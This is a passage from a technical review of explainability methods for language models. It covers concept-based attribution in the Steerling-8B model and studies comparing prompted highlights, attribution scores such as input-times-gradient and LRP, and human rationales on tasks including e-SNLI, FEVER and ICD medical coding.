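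Both tests have weaknesses. The judge must choose between "supports" and "contradicts", so a new text that does neither still gets a score, which could be high. The methods can also select different numbers of facts. This brings back the problem Huang and Chan identified, because a longer selection preserves more evidence and leaves less behind.

The more basic limitation is that a surrogate trained only on prompts and responses couldn't distinguish between two models that write the same biographies but rely on different facts. Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational, not causal. During training, ESCI can also query the target model with shortened prompts, which provides some causal evidence, but they treat this step as optional for standard benchmarks.

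### Training a language model for attribution

All these methods explain models that were not trained to be explainable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) proposes changing the training instead. It describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, whose output can be attributed to input tokens, to concepts such as "gradient descent" or "formal tone", and to similar passages in the training data.

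They define faithfulness by two conditions, which apply to a stated set of interventions, such as masking a token or switching off a concept. Agreement requires that the scores predict the effect of each intervention before anyone tries it:

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where the changes are in the logit of the output token and ξ is a tolerance. Validity requires that the model trained on inputs or internal states like those the intervention produces.

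It is hard for word scores to agree with the effect of every removal. In the film review from earlier sections, removing "superb" or "wonderful" alone lowers the probability by 0.02, but removing both lowers it by 0.45. Leave-one-out scores predict the single removals exactly but miss the joint effect by 0.41. Shapley values of 0.225 predict the joint effect but miss each single effect by 0.205. Because the words' effects don't add up in the model, no scores that are added to make predictions can match all three. Giving each word about 0.157 makes the largest error as small as possible, and it still misses each effect by about 0.137.

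Steerling meets the agreement condition for concepts by making their effects add up. A concept module sits between the main network and the final layer, and splits the network's internal vector h into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The final layer is linear, so each part adds a separate amount to the logit. If the concept "football" adds 2.0 to the logit of "striker", removing it and leaving the other parts unchanged lowers the logit by exactly 2.0.

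The sum is exact because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave out, so it would be exact even if the concepts meant nothing. Training makes the explanation informative by giving the concepts the right meaning and keeping the remainder small.

### How Steerling learns its concepts

To supply the concepts, Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million passages from 6.6 million documents. They grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts and trained an annotator to label over a trillion tokens of training text. Steerling's training combined four losses. The first trains the model to predict text, and the second trains it to recognise the labelled concepts. The third trains the unknown concepts to capture what the known ones miss, and the fourth penalises overlap between the two groups. Early in training, the module often receives the correct concept labels instead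 of its own predictions. Randomly dropping the remainder discourages the model from relying on it.

Masking input tokens is valid for Steerling because it is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in tokens hidden behind a mask token. The share of hidden tokens varies at random during training, so inputs with missing words resemble its training data. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* achieved something similar by fine-tuning classifiers on masked text, and Steerling extends the idea to pretraining.

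### The cost in task performance

Steerling was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. According to Madsen and colleagues, its average benchmark performance is within about 10 per cent of that of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That is a respectable result, but it doesn't show how much the concept module reduces performance, because the models differ in other ways too.

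Madsen and colleagues tested this more directly by training ordinary autoregressive models and diffusion models with and without the module, using four computing budgets and four to six model sizes for each. They conclude that the module causes a small, fixed shift in how performance scales, not a penalty that grows with size. In both families, prediction loss fell slightly faster with computation when the module was present.

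They acknowledge that part of this faster improvement is an artefact. The concept library is the same size in every model, so it makes up about 89 per cent of the parameters at the smallest scale and 4 per cent in Steerling. It therefore holds back the smallest models most, making later progress look steeper. Steerling's actual loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from the trend in the small models. The results make a growing penalty unlikely within the range tested, but the exact penalty at 8 billion parameters remains uncertain.

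### How many heuristics remain

Steerling still uses integrated gradients to score highlights of the input, but its baseline is the mask token, which the model has learned to treat as missing information. This removes an important heuristic, the choice between zeros, padding and other arbitrary baselines.

Researchers still choose the straight path, the number of steps and the rule for turning scores into a highlight by hand. Training with whole mask tokens covers the two ends of the path but not the mixtures of mask and word embeddings in between, although Madsen and colleagues say that the path runs through states the model has trained on. Masking a token and rerunning the model would avoid these mixtures, and their paper defines input attribution this way before turning to integrated gradients.

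The agreement condition also remains unproven for input tokens. The concept module makes the last step of the computation additive, but the network before it can still combine words in any way, as with "superb" and "wonderful". The paper's four interpretability metrics all concern concepts: whether the model detects them, whether the known and unknown ones overlap, how much of the prediction they account for, and whether they point to related words. None tests the scores for input tokens.

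Concept explanations replace old heuristics with new ones, such as the choice of library, the loss weights and the number of unknown concepts. They also still add up contributions over the tokens of a passage with equal weight. The approach requires training a model this way from the start, so developers who need to explain an existing model have to use one of the other methods.

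## Attribution scores compared with human highlights and with the model's own

Users can ask an instruction-following model which words led to its answer. This needs only one extra query and no gradients, so it also works on commercial models. Researchers can compare these prompted highlights with attribution scores and with the words people marked in the same text. In experiments so far, prompted highlights usually resemble people's more closely on tasks the model does well, but whether they are less faithful than attribution scores depends on the model and the test.

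### Agreement with annotators

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on e-SNLI, FEVER and MedicalBios, a dataset in which the task is to identify a medical occupation from a short biography. The table below gives token F1 in per cent, before any fine-tuning. For these results, each model had to name as many words as people had marked in the text, and the attribution methods selected the same number.

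| Model | Highlight | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Prompted | 40.1 | 26.2 | 44.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Input times gradient | 40.5 | 36.4 | 40.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | Prompted | 45.7 | 20.9 | 49.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | Input times gradient | 35.4 | 31.0 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Prompted | 43.1 | 28.8 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Input times gradient | 44.6 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prompted | 52.5 | 43.2 | 60.8 |
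| None | Random words | 26.5 | 33.9 | 22.0 |

The fixed formula trails prompting most on the biographies, where Llama 3's prompted highlights score 14 points higher. On e-SNLI, it matches prompting for two of the three open models. On FEVER, the open models' prompted highlights agree with human highlights less than randomly chosen words do.

This odd result probably comes from the length of the human highlights. A random selection as long as the highlights has an expected F1 equal to the share of the text that people marked, so annotators must have marked about a third of each FEVER text. A model would have to list dozens of words to match them, and Fayyaz and colleagues note that the models didn't always list the number of words requested. Even a list of good keywords has low recall if it is much shorter than the human highlights.

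Fayyaz and colleagues then fine-tuned the three open models on each task. Afterwards, input-times-gradient agreed with human highlights better than prompting did in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. The score for Llama 3's prompted highlights on e-SNLI fell from 43.1 to 30.0. Training the models to output labels may have weakened their ability to follow other instructions. If so, the comparison after fine-tuning is biased against prompting.

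### Masking the three highlights

To measure faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues masked each highlight and counted how often the prediction changed. This test was uninformative when the model's answer didn't depend on its input. Before fine-tuning, for example, Mistral gave the same e-SNLI answer even when every word was masked. The table therefore shows the percentage of predictions that changed on e-SNLI after fine-tuning, and on MedicalBios before fine-tuning, because the models already did well on MedicalBios.

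| Words masked | e-SNLI: Mistral | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | MedicalBios: Mistral | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 | 5.5 | 15.9 | 4.5 |
| Prompted | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 | 19.3 | 20.6 | 36.9 |
| Input times gradient | 41.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 37.4 | 28.8 |
| Marked by people | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 | 44.0 | 50.5 | 40.5 |

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that attribution is more faithful than prompting. After fine-tuning, input-times-gradient beat prompting in all nine combinations of model and dataset, though often by only a few texts on FEVER and MedicalBios. But prompted highlights sometimes contained fewer words than the test allowed, and masking fewer words changes fewer predictions. That may be why two of the models' prompted highlights did worse than random words on e-SNLI.

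The last column also goes against their conclusion. Llama 3, the newest of the open models, did the task well there without fine-tuning, and the highlights it gave when prompted changed more predictions than the formula's did.

Masking the words people marked changed the most predictions in every column, although the annotators knew nothing about the models. People mark the evidence for the correct label, and a model that has learned the task needs much of the same evidence. A formula that scores words one at a time can miss words that matter only together. Human highlights still don't explain any particular model, because they would be the same for a model that relied on something else.

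### Layer-wise relevance propagation on newer models

Brandl and Eberle (2024) reach a different conclusion in the latest version of *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. They tested Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B without fine-tuning, and asked for highlights only when the model's answer was correct. They computed attribution scores with input-times-gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

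LRP starts from the output score and passes it back through the network layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it according to how much each contributed. The share that reaches each input token is that token's importance score.

For example, if a unit has a share of 0.6 and two units in the layer below contributed 2 and 1 to it, the simplest rule gives those two units 0.4 and 0.2. Other kinds of layer need other rules, which researchers choose by hand. Brandl and Eberle used a different rule for attention in Mistral because it gave better faithfulness scores.

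They measured agreement with people by Cohen's κ:

| Task | Agreement with people (κ) |
|---|---|
| Film-review sentences in English, Danish and Italian | mostly 0.4–0.6, lowest 0.31 |
| News reports: physical and sexual violence against workers | 0.27–0.41 |
| News reports: excessive overtime | 0.21–0.48 |
| News reports: abusive working and living conditions | 0.19–0.27 |
| News reports: abuse of workers' vulnerability | 0.12–0.17 |
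| Evidence about climate claims | 0.12–0.24 |

Agreement was higher where a few keywords indicated the answer, such as "hours" for overtime. Language made less difference. The lowest values for film reviews were Mistral's in Danish and Italian (0.32 and 0.31) and Gemma's in Danish (0.33).

To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked tokens step by step in the film reviews and news reports, and measured how far the correct answer's probability lead over the alternative fell. Masking based on prompted highlights produced the steepest fall, especially in the first 5 to 10 per cent of tokens. LRP did better than input-times-gradient but was less effective at picking the first few tokens.

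This comparison is biased towards prompting. A prompted highlight is an unordered set of words, so Brandl and Eberle ordered it by searching for the tokens whose removal lowered the lead most, which is what the test measures. The attribution methods had to use their own rankings. Masking the prompted words in random order lowered the lead less. The comparison between prompted and human highlights is fairer because the search ordered both. In that comparison, the prompted highlights were at least as faithful over the first 10 per cent.

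The attribution methods were also at a disadvantage because they scored the whole prompt and often gave the highest scores to structural tokens, such as the marker that opens the input, which a prompted or human highlight can't contain. A user could exclude these tokens with one more hand-made rule, but LRP also favoured agency names, datelines and web addresses within the news reports. Function words like "the" and "of" made up 12 to 25 per cent of the tokens in LRP's selections, compared with 34 to 39 per cent in people's, so LRP's highlights read less like phrases.

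The two studies don't settle which kind of highlight is more faithful, because Fayyaz and colleagues' test is biased against prompting and Brandl and Eberle's favours it.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own prediction would change. Larger models succeeded more often (a correlation of 0.87 between size and success), and their edits overlapped more with the words that people had marked. This suggests that faithfulness and plausibility can improve together. But a model that understands the task well can also guess which edits would change any competent classifier's answer, without knowing anything about its own processing.

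Researchers can also train a model to report what an attribution method finds. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) builds training examples in which the model names the single word that the method scored highest. The model's answers can then be only as faithful as the attribution method itself.

### Whether a highlight helps predict the model

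Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested explanations without masking. They asked whether an explanation of one answer helps predict the same model's answer to another question about the same passage. They used 1,204 pairs of questions and three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5-mini made the predictions. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions, averaged over the three models.

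| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring word from a removal-based attribution method | −0.3 |
| Highest-scoring sentence from the same method | 13.8 |
| Model's explanation, written after its answer | 3.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning, written before its answer | 21.5 |

The attribution method helped the predictor quite a bit when it highlighted a sentence but not at all when it highlighted a word. The unit of text, which the user chooses, mattered more here than whether a formula or the model produced the explanation.

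Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's own answers and 18.2 on average when it predicted the other models' answers. Most of the reasoning's value therefore came from information about the passage and the task rather than about Llama itself.

### Asking GPT-4 and Gemini to quote evidence

A prompted highlight is only useful if the quoted words are in the text. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, tested this with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 300 texts from each of five datasets. These include SciFact (scientific claims compared with abstracts), WikiAttack (personal attacks in Wikipedia comments) and HealthFC (health claims checked against medical studies). The table shows, in percentages, how often each model failed to return any valid quote and how accurate GPT-4 was with and without quoting.

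| Dataset | No valid quote: GPT-4 | Gemini | GPT-4 accuracy: no quotes | Quotes first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 2.0 | 2.3 | 89.3 | 86.1 | 89.7 |
| SciFact | 0.3 | 0.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 87.0 |
| WikiAttack | 0.0 | 4.3 | 77.7 | 74.3 | 79.0 |
| Evidence Inference | 40.3 | 25.0 | 80.9 | 88.8 | 87.0 |
| HealthFC | 15.3 | 0.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 | 83.5 |

Quoting was reliable except in the two datasets with long documents, for which Elbakian and Carton used the GPT-4 Turbo variant. They report that quoting substantially improved accuracy on the same two datasets, but part of GPT-4's gain may be an artefact. Its 88.8 per cent on Evidence Inference is 159 correct answers out of 179, excluding the 121 texts where it returned no valid quote. If those texts were harder, accuracy would have risen even if quoting did not help. Gemini's gain of 3.2 points on HealthFC is more convincing,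 since it failed to quote in only one text.

The order of quote and answer made no significant difference for Gemini, but GPT-4 was more accurate on four of the five datasets when it answered first. Answering first makes the quote less faithful, however, because a quote written after the answer can't have influenced it.

Elbakian and Carton ask whether a bad quote is a sign of a wrong answer, but they don't claim that the quotes caused the answers. On SciFact, GPT-4's quotes had an average F1 of 0.76 against the human evidence when its answer was right and 0.11 when it was wrong. The figures were 0.85 and 0.15 on WikiAttack, but 0.37 and 0.29 on HealthFC.

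The large differences are probably due in part to examples with no human highlights. People marked nothing in comments that contain no attack, so if GPT-4 wrongly reports an attack in such a comment and quotes words as evidence, the quote automatically scores zero. The same applies to SciFact abstracts that don't address the claim. A reader can still use such a quote to spot the error, for instance when GPT-4 quotes a harmless phrase as an insult.

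### Medical coding

Hospitals assign standard codes for diagnoses and treatments to each patient's discharge summary, and they need to be able to check the evidence for each code. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026), an annotator with a medical degree highlighted the passages supporting each code in 150 summaries, and a second annotator checked some codes in 13 of them.

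They measured faithfulness for three coding models that use attention to highlight words for each code. When the strongest model, PLM-ICD, used only its 200 most-attended tokens (11 to 16 per cent of the text), its precision fell by 10 per cent with the 50 most common codes and by 25 per cent with the full set. The attention highlights were therefore fairly sufficient, but they hardly resembled what the annotators had marked. The table gives F1 in per cent for individual tokens and for exact passages.

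| Highlight | Token F1 | Passage F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD attention, 200 tokens | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Medical terms linked to codes | 6.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 27.8 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 2 Flash, prompted | 30.1 | 21.6 |
| Second annotator (13 summaries) | 53.3 | 31.6 |

The length of the attention highlights explains some of this gap. The annotator marked about 13 tokens per code on average, so a 200-token highlight containing all of them would have a token F1 of only about 12 per cent. In a later test on common codes, PLM-ICD's highlights had 50 tokens, which raises this limit to around 40 per cent, but they scored only 9.5 per cent.

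Gemini received a code and looked for supporting text without access to PLM-ICD, the model that assigned the code. Its highlights can help a person check whether the code is justified, but they give no information about why the model assigned it.

Li and colleagues then used Gemini's highlights to train coding models in two ways. One added a loss that pushed PLM-ICD's attention towards the words Gemini had highlighted, much like the plausibility loss in UNIREX. Token F1 rose only from 9.5 to 10.6, and coding performance barely changed, with a micro F1 (pooled over all codes) of 73.3 against 73.4.

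The other trained a new model to label passages directly with codes, so that each code comes with the passage that produced it. Its passage F1 was 26.5, compared with 4.1 for PLM-ICD and 18.2 for Gemini on the same test, though Gemini was better on individual tokens (29.4 against 21.8). The training made the highlights much more plausible but the codes less accurate, with a macro F1 for coding of 53.5 against PLM-ICD's 61.1. Li and colleagues measured faithfulness only for the original attention highlights, so it is unknown whether the gains in plausibility affected faithfulness.

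### Limits of human highlights as a standard

These comparisons treat human highlights as correct, but annotators often disagree. In the medical study, the first annotator marked about 80 per cent of the tokens the second marked, while the second marked only 44 per cent of the first's, so they differed mainly in how much to mark. For the climate claims, the three annotators had an average pairwise κ of 0.36. Gemma's 0.24 is far below a perfect score of 1 but is two-thirds of the agreement between people.

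A high score can also reflect a model's knowledge of the annotators' habits. When Li and colleagues added annotated examples from five summaries to Gemini's prompt, its token F1 for high blood pressure rose from 27.0 to 53.8. Such examples also pass on the annotators' mistakes. The examples for "long-term use of anticoagulants" included aspirin and Plavix, which are antiplatelet drugs with separate codes.

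Human highlights can also leave out words that a model needs. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied the faithfulness measures to human highlights in six datasets. In one example, the model had to check a text against the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. People marked the release date but not the album's title, and keeping only their highlight lowered the probability of the model's prediction by 0.995. In another text, people marked one insult but missed a second, so removing the highlight lowered the probability by only 0.001.

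Human highlights can also score poorly because of a fault in the model. In one example, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" on it in the other, and people marked only those two words. A person can see the contradiction from them, but the model's prediction changed when it was given only those words. In five of the six datasets, human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for simpler and less accurate models such as logistic regression.

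To make scores comparable between models, Carton and colleagues divide by the effect of removing everything. With p(empty) for the probability on an empty input, and the definitions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency used so far, their measures are

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / (p(x) − p(empty))

normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / (p(x) − p(empty))

Higher is better for both scores, which Carton and colleagues limit to between 0 and 1. If the model gives an empty input a 0.50 probability of being positive, the divisor for the invented film review is 0.45. The highlight "superb" then has a normalised sufficiency of 0.89 but a normalised comprehensiveness of only 0.04. Normalising matters most when people mark nothing, as in comments without an attack. If a model predicts "no attack" by default, an empty highlight looks perfectly sufficient before the score is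 normalised.

Finally, a model may be right for reasons that people didn't mark. Elbakian and Carton took texts where GPT-4 had quoted little of the evidence people had marked, removed that evidence and asked again. GPT-4 still answered correctly for 38 of 50 texts from Evidence Inference and 103 of 150 from HealthFC. They take this as a sign that the texts contained other usable evidence, in which case the low agreement with human highlights was hardly an error. GPT-4 may also have guessed or already known the medical facts. If it relied on that knowledge, no highlight could show the real reason for its answer.
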